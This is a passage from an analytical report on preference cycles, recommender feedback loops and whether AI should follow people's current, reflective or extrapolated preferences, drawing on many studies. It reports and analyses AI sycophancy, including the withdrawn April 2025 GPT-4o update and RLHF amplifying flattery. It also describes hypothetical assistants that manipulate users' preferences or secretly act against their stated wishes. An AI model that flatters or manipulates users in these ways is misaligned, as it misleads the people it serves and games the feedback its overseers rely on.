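*Assessing the Impact of Music Recommendation Diversity on Listeners* (Porcaro, Gómez and Castillo, 2022) came closer to measuring taste. Its 110 participants, all in southern Europe, did not know or like electronic music particularly well. They spent four weeks without recommendations, received a mix of electronic music every weekday for four weeks, then spent another four weeks without. Half received more varied mixes than the others. The researchers recorded listening habits, asked about attitudes to the music, and tested for associations that participants might not report. They found that varied recommendations made listeners more open to the genre, and that exposure weakened both positive and negative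 attachments to it. Because everyone received electronic music, comparing the two groups isolates the effect of variety. Estimating the effect of hearing the music at all requires comparing participants with their earlier selves.

*A Field Test of Bandit Algorithms for Recommendations* (2023) explains that public datasets often omit the sequence of recommendations each person received and how they responded. Without that sequence, nobody can work out how earlier recommendations affected later tastes.

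### Whether the loop narrows or entrenches

An AI that learns from people it has influenced may end up learning its own influence back. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* includes a theorem about when this goes wrong. One AI and N − 1 people are all trying to estimate the same unknown quantity. Each person gathers her own evidence, the AI combines what people believe, and people then treat its answer as independent evidence, although their own beliefs went into it. The same evidence is therefore counted again and again. Write λ₁ for how much the AI trusts each person and λ₂ for how much each person trusts the AI, where 1 means full trust. The group fails to settle on the truth when

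(N − 1)λ₁λ₂ > 1

With 100 people, the condition is met when both kinds of trust are slightly above 0.1. For very large groups, the condition is less alarming than it looks, because people tend to give each voice less weight as the number of voices grows. The theorem also concerns a quantity that has a true value, and there is no true value for the best width of a coat.

The researchers then looked for a loss of variety in the ideas about morality, politics and religion that 167,062 users typed to a chatbot over a year. Variety fell over time among people using GPT-4 and rose among people using GPT-3.5. On the main measure, the trend bent downwards when the service switched to an updated version of either model, in all three cases with data. Among the heaviest users, all six measures of variety pointed to a loss after updates, but only two were statistically significant. The researchers call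 this early-stage evidence. People may also have begun to bring different tasks to the chatbot, and what they type about is only loosely related to what they want.

Other evidence suggests that AI does not simply narrow what people want. In the news-feed audit reported in *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026), the articles shown to users were more varied than the ones they clicked, so at least some of the narrowing came from what users chose to read. In *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, an AI tried either to strengthen or to weaken people's existing political views in conversation. The conversations reduced people's confidence in their views for up to 21 days, but the researchers found no evidence that the AI could increase it.

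A feed algorithm can change people's opinions in ways that switching it off doesn't reverse. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 American users of the social network X to its algorithmic feed or a chronological one for about seven weeks. Switching the algorithm on moved chronological-feed users' opinions on policy and current events towards conservative positions by 0.12 standard deviations, but switching it off had no comparable effect on people who already used it. Part of the reason is that the algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, whose posts they kept seeing after it was switched off.

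The people in the two halves of this experiment had already chosen different feeds, so they may have differed in other ways. Still, the result shows why removing a system may not reveal what its users would have wanted without it. The algorithm also had no detectable effect on which party people identified with, which suggests that some political attachments are steadier than related opinions.

These experiments followed people for very different lengths of time.

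| Study | What the researchers measured | Last measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Costello and colleagues | Belief | After a later correction |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, debates | Opinion | 5 to 10 months after one conversation |
| Velez and colleagues | Opinion | After 8 weeks of use |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Opinion, and accounts followed | After about 7 weeks on the assigned feed |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, petitions | Choice | Same session |
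| Hackenburg and colleagues, donations | Choice | About 4.5 months after one conversation |
| Porcaro and colleagues | Attitude to a kind of music | 4 weeks after recommendations ended |
| Kirk and colleagues | Liking, and wish for more | After 4 weeks of use |

### Faster, slower or frozen fashions

None of these researchers compared how long a fashion lasts with and without AI. The models of fashion from earlier in this report can suggest what to look for, but they differ on the direction of the effect.

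AI could speed up fashions by helping people find and copy new styles sooner. In Matsuyama's model of conformists and nonconformists, people who reconsider their choice of colour twice as often go through the same cycle in half the time. Porcaro and colleagues describe field evidence from Lee and Hosanagar that recommendations led people to explore products that were new to them, but that different people tended to explore the same ones. That looks like copying, but it doesn't establish that anyone moved on from one style to the next sooner.

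Personalised feeds could have the opposite effect in the same model. Matsuyama's cycle depends on people often seeing the other type, and they would do so less often if their feeds mostly showed them people like themselves. The eleven-month cycle was calculated with 60 per cent of people as conformists and with β, the bias towards meeting the other type, at 0.8. If β falls to 0.65 and nothing else changes, the cycle takes about three years, and the share of conformists in blue swings between about 18 and 82 per cent instead of 39 and 61. Once β falls below 0.6, the cycle stops and one colour becomes a lasting custom among the conformists. A feed that showed conformists many unconventional musicians would raise β and could start the cycle again.

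The same kind of personalisation that could end a fashion in colours could strengthen one in the café model, where fashion depends on natives hearing about a new café before tourists do. An app that passed the news mainly among natives would widen that gap and make the café more fashionable for a while. If an app told everyone on the same day, natives would have no head start and the fashion would never begin.

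An AI trained on old data might keep recommending styles that people have left behind, but the effect would depend on the age of the data and the length of the cycle. Suppose everyone, like the coat buyer, switched between wide and narrow cuts each year and tended to take an assistant's advice. An assistant using last year's purchases would recommend the cut people had just abandoned, which would weaken the cycle. One using purchases from two years ago would recommend the cut they currently liked and reinforce the cycle. One that never updated would recommend the same cut every year and could eventually stop the cycle. None of this can be tested with the chatbot logs, because the researchers measured how varied people's ideas were, not how quickly particular ideas came and went.

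The longest follow-up in the table is ten months, which is shorter than a single phase of the coat buyer's cycle, and women's fashions have taken about twenty years to return. Researchers who measure a taste only twice also can't tell whether it has faded for good or will return. To find out whether AI changes a cycle, they would have to measure the same people's tastes repeatedly through at least one full cycle and compare them with people whose tastes AI had not influenced. Such people are getting harder to find. A third of the participants in the trial of warm and cold chatbots had already used AI for companionship or emotional support in the year before it began.

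## Aligning to current revealed preferences

The simplest target for an AI is whatever a person chooses now. If she asks for a wide coat this year, the assistant buys one, and if she asks for a narrow coat next year, it buys that too. Recommender systems that rank by clicks already roughly follow this rule, and so do chatbots that learn from users' ratings. The rule is convenient for developers, but there is also a moral argument for it, which is that people have authority over their own lives, their choices are the best evidence of what they want, and nobody else is entitled to overrule them.

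### Whose life it is

Bernheim (2016), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, gives economists' version of the argument. It assumes that each person is the best judge of her own well-being, that stable and coherent preferences govern her judgements, and that those preferences guide her choices. Suppose a policy would lead a woman to eat a salad instead of a sandwich. Economists can't measure directly whether that is good for her, but they can find out whether she would choose the salad. If she would, they conclude that she is better off with it.

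Bernheim gives up the premise that people have stable preferences. He thinks they probably combine the many sides of their experience into one judgement only when they have to choose or answer a question. He keeps the premise that each person is the best judge of her own life, because her views about it come first when the life is hers, and because she knows how she feels while others have to guess.

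When tastes cycle, people's knowledge of their own preferences becomes a much weaker reason to defer to their current choices than their right to decide for themselves. A coat buyer knows how much she likes wide coats this year, but she doesn't have the same direct knowledge of how she will feel next year, and an assistant with ten years of her dated receipts may predict that better than she can. She still has the right to choose, just as a couple has the right to marry even if someone else correctly predicts that they will divorce.

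Bernheim argues, against those who would overrule people's choices, that behavioural research has found only mistakes about what leads to what, not mistakes in what people ultimately want. In his example, Norma chooses between two closed boxes. The red one contains apples and the yellow one pears, but she misremembers and thinks the yellow one contains bananas. She likes bananas best and pears least, so she picks the yellow box. Her only mistake is about what the box contains. Someone who thinks she ought to like pears more merely has a different idea of a good life.

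An assistant can correct a mistake about the boxes by telling the woman what is in them and then letting her choose. It could handle the coat the same way, by showing her her old receipts and then buying whatever she asks for.

Von Weizsäcker defends respecting people's choices by comparing them to votes, without claiming that the choices improve well-being. A vote is valid whatever led the voter to cast it, and he thinks a free society should treat other personal decisions the same way. The comparison is attractive when circumstances shape preferences, because an AI would not have to work out whether a wish came from habit, friends or advertising. But a ballot is secret, which protects the voter from pressure. Voters also get to choose again after a few years, while someone who sells a house has no scheduled chance to reverse the sale.

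### Alice's two instructions

Alice, from the first section, told her assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food and then asked it for fast food. Following her current choice means ordering the food. But the earlier instruction was also her choice, so the appeal to her authority over her own life supports both choices.

In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) try to judge welfare from choices alone. They argue that choices can guide policy "because they are choices", whether or not any preference lies behind them. They separate the options from what they call ancillary conditions, such as the time of choosing or which option is the default. These conditions may affect what a person picks, but a planner does not count them as part of what the person gets. One option is unambiguously chosen over another if the person never picks the second when the first is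 available, whatever the ancillary conditions.

This relation cannot contain a cycle. Suppose A were unambiguously chosen over B, B over C, and C over A. If she were offered all three, A would rule out B, B would rule out C, and C would rule out A, so she could not pick any of them, but she has to pick something. Bernheim and Rangel also prove that any other relation that never overrules a choice makes fewer distinctions than this one.

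When tastes change, the relation avoids cycles by ranking very few options. The coat buyer would choose a wide coat over a plain one in a wide year, and the plain one in a narrow year. Her choices between the other pairs also reverse, so the relation ranks none of the three coats against each other. It would rule out a torn plain coat if an intact one were available, since she would never pick the torn one. The relation also fails to rank the homes of the woman who moves between a flat, a house and a cottage, if what she is used to counts as an ancillary condition. She would choose each home over each of the others under one condition and reject it under another.

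Bernheim and Rangel discuss a conflict like Alice's, in which someone chooses one thing in advance and another when the time comes. Some people trust the advance choice because it is free of temptation, while others trust the later one because people appreciate a reward properly only in the moment. Alice can't settle this by saying beforehand which choice should count, because that is another advance choice. If we then ask her whether that choice should count, her answer raises the same question again, and so on without end.

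They do allow evidence from outside a person's choices to disqualify a choice if she misunderstood her options. Their example is American visitors to Britain who look only left before stepping into the road, although they know that traffic comes from the right. They argue similarly about addiction. They think cues associated with a drug disrupt the brain's forecasts of reward, so they would rely on choices made in other conditions, such as commitments made in advance. The assistant therefore has grounds to hold Alice to her first instruction if she has forgotten what her doctor told her, but her choices provide no such grounds if she remembers it and wants a burger anyway.

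### What people click and what they say they want

Most recommender systems never receive an instruction as clear as Alice's, so they have to infer what people want from their behaviour. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) describes a party guest who absent-mindedly empties a bowl of crisps. The host could conclude that the guest loves crisps and refill the bowl, though the guest may be hoping that someone will take it away.

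Their model gives each user an impulsive side and a reflective side. After each item in a feed, there is a chance p that it hooks the impulsive side, which carries her straight on to the next one. Otherwise the reflective side decides whether to stay. After each item there is also a chance q that the reflective side still wants more. Once it has had enough, further items are worth nothing to it. If an item she still wants is worth v on average, and the same time spent elsewhere is worth W, the basic rules of the model give

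items per visit = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit per visit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − W p/(1 − p)

In the table v is 2 and W is 1, and the numbers are invented.

| Feed | q | p | Items per visit | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| More items worth seeing | 0.875 | 0.5 | 9 | 7 |
| More hooks | 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| Still more hooks | 0.8 | 0.85 | 0 | 0 |

She spends equally long on the two middle feeds, but one does her far more good. Even a platform that wanted to make her happy could not tell them apart if it measured only how long she stayed. With slightly more hooks, a visit would do her more harm than good. She foresees this and stops visiting, so her use of the platform climbs until she quits.

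Kleinberg and colleagues assume that a person's reflective preferences represent what the person really wants. That is a judgement about which preferences count. Choices made while scrolling don't support it, though the choice to quit by deleting an app gives it some support.

Surveys show that the gap between behaviour and stated wishes varies with the content. Twitter's own experiments found that its engagement algorithm made people spend more time on the platform. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues collected tweets from the feeds of 806 American Twitter users and asked them whether they wanted to see tweets like each one. The users rated the algorithm's picks 0.06 standard deviations higher than the latest tweets from accounts they followed, but for political tweets they rated its picks 0.18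 standard deviations lower.

Clicks are a better guide to broad interests. For 77 per cent of the 698 people in the news audit *When Exposure Is Not Attention*, the category they clicked most was among their stated interests, although stated interests missed much of the variety in what they read. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) suggests that the two differ because clicks and views disproportionately record fast, emotional reactions.

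Ranking by stated wishes isn't obviously better for public debate. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked the tweets this way, the feeds became less angry, less partisan and less hostile. But they became less partisan and less hostile almost entirely because they contained fewer tweets from political opponents and less hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same.

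### Flattery learned from approval

A chatbot that learns from approval can earn it by being useful or by telling people what they like to hear. Researchers call the latter sycophancy, which includes agreeing with users who are wrong.

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions, and the company began withdrawing it three days later. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's explanation that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had weakened the main reward signal. Some testers had found the model slightly "off", but *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that favourable ratings in user trials persuaded OpenAI to launch it. Those ratings would justify the launch if AI should align to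 users' current revealed preferences.

OpenAI says in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it relied too much on short-term feedback and plans to give long-term satisfaction more weight. This change should discourage empty praise, but it has the same problem as real-time reward, since a system scored on satisfaction months later can raise its score by changing what satisfies people.

Experiments published in 2026 suggest that people often prefer flattering AI. *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (Lee, 2026) describes a study in which Hall and Hart had 438 people discuss a relationship problem with a chatbot, which was agreeable for some and challenging for others. People liked the agreeable version more and were keener to use it again, but those who had the challenging version felt they had learned more. A chatbot with no special instructions had much the same effect as the agreeable one. *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가* (Lee,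 2026) covers an experiment by Cheng and colleagues with 2,405 people. After one conversation with a flattering AI, people were surer that they were right and less willing to apologise, yet they trusted that AI more.

A slight bias in people's ratings can become a large one in a model. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses a standard form of training that multiplies the odds of each answer by e^(βr), where r is the answer's learned score and β is how strongly training favours high scores. Suppose raters prefer an answer that agrees with a user's mistake to one that corrects it 55 per cent of the time. Under the usual model of noisy choice, the agreeing answer then has a score advantage of ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. If the model agreed with such mistakes 20 per cent of the time before training, it would agree with them 23 per cent of the time when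 β is 1, 41 per cent when β is 5 and 65 per cent when β is 10.

Shapira and colleagues tested real reward models and found that answers agreeing with a false belief scored higher than answers correcting it on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the prompts they tested. Choosing the highest-scoring of many answers made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the rest. They propose subtracting a penalty from the score of answers that endorse a false belief. In the example, a penalty of 0.2 would exactly cancel the raters' bias. The penalty is a sensible repair, but it overrules some of the raters' choices.

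Later studies suggest that approval is only part of the cause. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) compared preferred and rejected answers in three collections of human ratings. The preferred answer was more often the more agreeable one, by margins of 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, and this preference was often strongest where agreement was appropriate. When users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters, the margin was 23.4 points in one collection and slightly negative in another, so who rates the answers, and how, seems to matter.

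Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three open models after each stage of training. After the models had learned to imitate example answers, but before any preference training, they already showed at least 92 per cent of the sycophancy they would show after preference training. Preference training increased sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. These were small models with published training recipes, so the result doesn't rule out a larger effect in a product like ChatGPT. It does mean developers can't expect to remove flattery just by changing how they use ratings.

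Giving a model information about the user can make it more sycophantic. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that, across 14 models, placing a profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. An assistant that someone uses for years would have a very detailed profile of them.

### Lasting purchases and easier wants

When preferences cycle, current choices give a definite answer on any given day. Whether it is a good answer depends mainly on how long its effects last. The coat buyer rates a coat in the favoured cut 10, one in the other cut 2 and a plain one 7. If her current taste will prevail for a share s of the coat's life, the coat she wants now beats the plain one when

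10s + 2(1 − s) > 7

which means that s must be above 5/8. A coat that lasts one year passes easily, but a coat that lasts two years fails, because s is then 1/2. If she could hire a new coat each year, following her current taste would score 20 over the two years, compared with 14 for the plain coat. The cycle does harm only when she can't cheaply change her mind.

Moving house is harder to undo. An assistant that acts on every current preference would move the woman from the flat to the house, then to the cottage, then back to the flat, each time at her request. She would pay for three removals. Finding a buyer and packing used to give her time to reconsider, and a more efficient assistant would leave her less of that time.

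If designers score the system on a person's choices over months, it has the same incentive to make her wants easier to satisfy as it has under real-time reward. If they score only her present choice, flattery can still raise the score. Carroll and colleagues give a second version of Alice's story, in which designers have trained her assistant to maximise her future satisfaction. It learns that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than encouraging her to eat well, so it ends up supporting her unhealthy habits, and she is content. Judged by any of her later choices, the assistant would seem to have served her well.

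Current choices are easier to learn from data than any other target, but the data show only what someone picked from the available options. The coat buyer's receipts come from shops that stocked all three cuts, so they don't show whether she would choose a plain coat or a wide one if narrow coats were in fashion but sold out. Applying Bernheim and Rangel's relation requires knowing what she would choose in cases like that.

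### Delays, promises and rules against pressure

Someone who wants to keep aligning AI to people's choices can add a cooling-off period, so that the assistant acts on a large request only if the person still wants it after a delay. The enforced breaks that Kleinberg and colleagues discuss do this on a small scale, interrupting the impulsive side so that the reflective side can decide. A delay works well against an impulse that fades overnight, but less well against a slow cycle. A one-week delay would stop only the coats the woman requests in the last week of each phase. A one-year delay would stop every wide or narrow coat, and a two-year delay would let them all through, because the old taste would be back by then.

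Binding requests made in advance protect against temptations people can foresee. They also give the earlier self power over the later one, which is dangerous when the earlier self is mistaken. When wide coats are in fashion, the coat buyer might sincerely tell her assistant never to buy her a narrow one. A reasonable compromise would let Alice cancel her instruction, but only after a waiting period she had set herself. The instruction would also lapse after a few months unless she renewed it. This still favours her earlier choice for a day or two, but it doesn't bind her indefinitely. Alice can still buy a burger herself if the assistant declines to order one. If it controlled her bank card, she would need a quicker way to cancel.

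Separate rules could deal with influence on people's choices, as they do in elections. Election officials count votes cast for bad reasons, but ballot secrecy makes it hard to pressure voters. Von Weizsäcker describes an imaginary "decision box" that would protect other choices in the same way. Its walls include privacy, property rights and fair legal procedures. An AI could likewise serve whatever people choose, under separate rules that forbid it to deceive them or exploit their weaknesses.

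This is the most promising of the replies, because it doesn't require anyone to decide which of a person's tastes are authentic. But a polling booth works by keeping other people out, whereas an AI assistant selects the options, describes them and sees what the person picks. Rules against pressure would therefore have to cover how the assistant presents choices, and somebody would have to check that it followed them. The checking could be automated, but Shapira and colleagues warn that a system trained against an imperfect detector of agreement may learn to exploit the detector's errors.

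### Where current choices work well

Current choices are a good target when a decision is easy to reverse, the person understands the options, and the system has done little to shape her preference. Choices of song, lunch or bicycle colour usually meet these conditions. A mistake does little harm and she can correct it herself, whereas a system that second-guessed her would need a theory of her true interests even for these minor decisions.

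Current revealed preferences are also a better guide when the choice is an explicit request than when it is a click. Someone who asks for an hour of videos about volcanoes gives the system more evidence of what they want than someone who did not stop watching them. The listener whose taste alternates each month between jazz and folk can ask for what she wants to hear, and ask for something else if she changes her mind.

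## Aligning to reflective preferences

Following someone's current choices works badly when the result outlasts the taste behind it, as when the coat buyer picks a coat one year and wears it for two. She could instead ask her assistant to buy what she would want if she thought it over properly. People often trust their second thoughts more than their first, which is why they sleep on decisions.

But there are several ways to work out her reflective preferences, and the assistant might choose a different coat depending on which it uses. It could correct only her false beliefs, buy whatever she will approve of afterwards, or follow the tastes she is glad to have. It could also try to predict what she would want after thinking for much longer than anyone has time for.

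### Correcting mistakes

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) describes Fred, who wants a diamond and asks a friend for box A, unaware that the diamond is in box B. Like Norma, who chose a box of pears hoping for bananas, he is wrong only about what the boxes contain. The case for correcting him is strong because his aim stays the same and he would agree as soon as he looked inside.

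Mistakes of reasoning are harder to identify. Pettigrew (2022), in *Nudging for changing selves*, discusses someone who pays £140 a month into a pension and could pay £200. The extra £60 would do her more good in retirement than it does now, but she cares much less about her retired self than about herself today. If caring less is irrational, careful thought would lead her to pay more, but if it is merely how she feels, she would stay at £140. Philosophers and economists disagree about which it is, so an assistant that corrects people's reasoning has to take a side.

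The coat buyer might also be wrong about how long her taste will last. In a year when she loves wide coats, she may expect to love them for good, and her assistant could show her ten years of dated receipts that suggest otherwise. She could then reasonably choose the plain coat if she wants to please the person she will be next year, or the wide one if she regards next year's taste as a lapse.

### Being glad afterwards

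People who have lived with a decision usually know more about it than they did beforehand, which is the argument for judging a decision by whether the person is glad of it later. Parents rely on this argument when they tell a child she will thank them one day.

*Better Off, As Judged By Themselves* (Sunstein, 2017) discusses such a test for nudges, which are ways of presenting a choice that steer people while leaving every option open. Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler hold that a nudge should make people better off by their own judgement. In one of Sunstein's examples, a professor named Edna meant to join her university's pension plan but never got round to it. When the university starts enrolling staff automatically, she stays in and is glad. The test works well for Edna because she wanted the pension both before and after the nudge.

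It works less well for Mary, who starts with no view about health insurance. She likes and keeps whichever plan is the default, whether it's a cheap one with limited cover or an expensive one with generous cover. Sunstein accepts that her approval can't be used to choose between the defaults, because either default would lead her to approve of it. The criterion still rules out a plan she would dislike. To choose among the rest, he suggests looking directly at people's welfare, or at what informed people pick when they make an active choice.

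Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, find the same problem in life-changing experiences, after which people might be happy whichever way they chose. Pettigrew thinks the problem is worse, because later approval can also favour the wrong choice. He gives the case of Deborah, who has a virus. A child she conceives now would very probably develop an aggressive cancer at about forty, but if she waits three months the risk will be gone. If she doesn't wait, she will come to love her child and be glad she had that one, but this is a bad reason not to wait.

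He then imagines a government that nudges people without children to adopt. The table shows how much two such people value each kind of life.

| | Before: child-free | Before: parent | After adopting: child-free | After adopting: parent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 12 | 8 | 4 | 128 |
| Second person | 120 | 128 | 8 | 12 |

The first person would rather not adopt, but the government nudges him to. Once he has a child he is glad of the nudge, so it passes the test, even though it pushed him towards something he did not want and changed what he wanted. Requiring approval both before and after would block this nudge but still allow the second. The second person slightly prefers parenthood at both times, yet he ends up rating his life at 12, when he could have stayed child-free and kept rating it at 120.

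Pettigrew's own solution is to average the ratings of a person's earlier and later selves. If the earlier self gets three quarters of the weight, this blocks the second nudge but allows the first, because a rating of 128 outweighs the earlier self's reluctance. So an AI could still win approval for a change by making people enthusiastic enough about it. We also can't tell from the ratings whether the second person is worse off or only harder to please, as with the solicitor's two outlooks.

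Asking at both times doesn't solve the problem of cycles either. The woman who moves between a flat, a house and a cottage has adaptive preferences, so she approves of every move both before and after it. The coat buyer's answer depends on when the assistant asks, because she is glad of a wide coat when wide coats are in fashion and regrets it when narrow ones are. Scoring an AI on later approval would also give it much the same incentive as final reward, the objective that always favoured converting Bob to conspiracy theories.

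### Preferences about preferences

In 1971 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt compared two people addicted to the same drug. One hates his addiction, so he wants the drug but also wants to act on a different desire. The other doesn't care which of his desires he acts on. Frankfurt was writing about free will, but his distinction suggests that AI could aim to serve the desires a person wants to act on. This approach is appealing because the person sets the standard herself, so nobody else has to decide which of her desires are foolish.

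This could help Alice's assistant decide between her two instructions about fast food. If she asks for the burger while wishing she didn't want it, her wish is a reason for the assistant to refuse.

But once she is hungry, she might decide that the first instruction was moralistic. Pettigrew (2021), in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, points out that preferences about preferences often change along with the preferences they are about. He also asks why preferences about preferences should take priority, since a person can resolve a conflict between the two by changing either. Someone who grew up ashamed of a harmless pleasure might do better to give up the shame than the pleasure.

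In *Preference Change and Interpersonal Comparisons of Welfare*, Voorhoeve works out what happens when both levels of preference change. He distinguishes limited preferences, which are between situations while a person's outlook stays the same, from extended preferences, which are between combinations of a situation and an outlook. His example is Paul, a struggling artist who could become a successful banker. Paul's extended preferences cover life as a banker who loves banking and no longer cares about art.

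To measure that view, Voorhoeve gives 1 to the best combination by Paul's present standards and 0 to the worst. Every other combination gets the number p at which Paul would be indifferent between having it for certain and taking a gamble with probability p of the best combination and 1 − p of the worst. As an artist, Paul gives his present life 0.8 and the banker's life 0.3. If he became the banker, he would give the banker's life 1.

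One could judge each life by the outlook he would have while living it. Banking then scores higher, 1 to 0.8, but this method ignores his wish to remain someone who loves art. Voorhoeve thinks this wish matters, because being committed to a cause, a friend or a partner includes wanting to go on caring about them. A person who ranked outlooks only by how easily he could satisfy them would have no such commitments. Alternatively, one could judge both lives by the outlook he has now. But if he became a banker, this method would count turning him back into an artist as an improvement, even though he would then see it as a loss. Neither method is satisfactory, even when nobody has coerced or deceived him.

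The difficulty arises only when extended preferences change. In another of Voorhoeve's examples, a woman who cares only about pleasure plans a birthday dinner of fish, but by the day of the dinner she prefers steak. She still wants only pleasure from dinner, so steak is clearly better.

The coat buyer's cycle is equally harmless if she regards her taste in coats much as she does the weather. She can then rank combinations such as a plain coat in a wide year and a narrow coat in a narrow year, which lets the assistant compare across years, as her receipts did not. If her ranking matches the ratings she gives each year, the plain coat comes out ahead whenever the assistant asks. But she might spend every wide year dreading becoming someone who wears narrow coats, and every narrow year dreading the opposite. Her extended preferences would then cycle too, so the assistant could not use them to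 decide between the coats.

### Thinking for longer than anyone can

Some errors survive because almost everyone shares them. Yudkowsky mentions racially segregated buses, which some living people remember, and asks which of today's ordinary practices will look as bad in the future. An AI that served present values or obeyed a list of principles from its programmers would preserve such errors.

He proposes that a very powerful AI should begin by working out humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition". This is roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish to be and had developed further together, to the extent that their wishes would then agree. The procedure could itself be replaced or switched off if people's extrapolated wishes favoured that.

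The essay uses "muddle" for wishes that contradict themselves, such as those of a person who would not want a banana tomorrow if she got one but would complain if she didn't. The man who sold his piano and then missed it was in much the same position. "Spread" refers to extrapolations that could go several ways. Under the proposal, an early version of the AI should stop or call a programmer instead of guessing when there is too much of either. It would therefore give no answer for some cycles, which fails the test of dealing with cycles but is safer than giving a confident wrong answer.

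The result of long reflection may also depend on its starting point and order. Suppose we score a reader's view of how sociable her life should be from −10 for solitude to +10 for constant company, and she starts at 0. A good book in praise of company moves her up 4 points, and an equally good book in praise of solitude moves her down 4. But she dismisses a book if her view is already more than 3 points in the opposite direction. If she reads about company first, she reaches +4, dismisses the case for solitude and stays there. If she reads about solitude first, she ends at −4. Reading both books again moves her further from 0.

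In the 1990s the philosophers David Sobel and Connie Rosati raised related objections to theories that define a person's good as what she would want with full information. She might have to live both a nun's life and a gambler's life to know what each is like, and living one could change how the other feels. Von Weizsäcker's second theorem avoided a similar problem by assuming that what people eventually buy doesn't depend on their initial tastes. Anyone who expects all careful reflection to lead to the same preferences makes a similar assumption about arguments and experiences.

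Someone has to choose the procedure, and asking the person to approve it may not help, because the reader who ended at +4 and the one who ended at −4 both think they read the books in a sensible order. *The self-unalignment problem*, an essay on AI and people's inner conflicts, suggests that people's preferences and their preferences about preferences can probably settle into many stable combinations, possibly infinitely many. Yudkowsky also allows that different reasonable starting definitions of volition might lead to different stable results, or all to the same one.

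A defender of idealised reflection can reply that the different results would still have a lot in common. Both readers would object to being cheated or poisoned. Yudkowsky requires less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. If people's distant future selves had an 80 per cent chance of prizing cheesecake for reasons nobody can now understand, that would be a good reason to stop people destroying cheesecakes but a poor reason to fill everyone's lives with cheesecake. Later in the essay, however, he moves these requirements out of the core design because demanding so much agreement could make the programmers' first attempt too hard to correct.

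### Reflection inside a circle

Some preference cycles seem to have an obvious solution. In Pettigrew's example of temptation, a person wants to spend five minutes on social media, prefers to stay for thirty once he has logged on, and thinks again after logging off that five would have been best. Most people would side with the preference he holds before and after. Mitrouchev and Buonomo (2023), in *Identity, ethics and behavioural welfare economics*, quote a doubt that Sunstein raised in 2019 about even this. Something a person rejects in advance and regrets later might still be one of the best experiences of his life.

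The coat buyer can't use this solution anyway, because her preferences for wide and narrow coats alternate, so each comes both before and after the other. Mitrouchev and Buonomo also consider counting how many of a person's past and future selves favour each option. For her, the count would be a tie or would depend on the years in which it began and ended.

The woman with three homes can reflect without making any mistake and still not settle in one, because she always ranks the next home on her circuit first and the one after that last. Even if an assistant gave her all the facts about the three homes and a month to think before every move, she would keep moving from one to the next.

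She chooses differently if she knows about the circle. Suppose she lives in the flat, cares only about which home she ends up in, and has three more chances to move. At the last chance, she will go to whichever home she then ranks first. If she moved to the house before then, she would get used to it and end up in the cottage, which she now ranks last. So she stays in the flat until the last chance and then moves to the house.

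Foresight saves her two moves, but it doesn't identify a best home. If she had started in the house, the same reasoning would have led her to the cottage, and if she had started in the cottage, to the flat. Three women with identical psychology could all reflect perfectly and settle in three different homes. The reasoning also starts from the last chance to move, so it can't be used if there isn't one.

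Knowing about a cycle can settle a choice when it leads someone to give enough weight to her other tastes. In a wide year, let w be the weight the coat buyer gives to today's taste when she judges next year, and 1 − w the weight she gives to the taste she will have by then. A wide coat scores 10 for this year and 10w + 2(1 − w) for next year, while a plain coat scores 14 in all. She chooses the plain coat when

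12 + 8w < 14

which means that w must be below 1/4. The same sum applies to the narrow coat in a narrow year, so her considered answer no longer depends on the date. If w is above 1/4, she can know all about her cycle and still change her mind every year.

Foresight also helps when a cycle of preferences costs money and gives nothing in return. The piano owner would have kept his piano if he had foreseen the whole sequence, whereas Day's holidaymaker had no reason to change her plans.

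### When an AI guides the reflection

An AI could steer the reader of the two books just by choosing which one she reads first. That choice would decide whether she ends at +4 or −4, and the AI wouldn't have to tell her anything untrue. Kanwal and Tran's rule against increasing factual error would allow either order. If the designers score the AI on how well it satisfies the preferences she ends up with, it has a reason to choose the order that leads to the preference it can satisfy more easily.

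The AI could instead predict what she would conclude and act on the prediction. If designers fixed the starting point and the procedure in advance, as a form of the privileged-reward objective, the AI could not improve its score merely by changing her real opinions. But it might act against everything she now says. *The self-unalignment problem* gives the example of someone who asks an AI to choose a holiday with a partner. The AI predicts that, after simulated years of inner dialogue, this person would want to break up, so it books somewhere horrible to provoke a quarrel. Even if the prediction were correct, the person would have had no chance to think it through or reject it.

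The same essay considers letting people deliberate about their values for thousands of years in a protected setting. It objects that an AI able to run this reliably would already have to be well aligned.

Several of Yudkowsky's safeguards limit how far an AI may act on conclusions that people can't follow. He uses "distance" to mean how hard it would be to explain a conclusion to the person as she is now. Between friends he would allow only short distances, so if someone has heard the argument and still disagrees, the friend should accept that person's decision. He makes an exception for a genie, because he thinks that warning someone a wish is dangerous and then granting it anyway is hardly better than killing them. The exception is understandable when a wish could be fatal, but it gives the most powerful systems the most room to overrule people.

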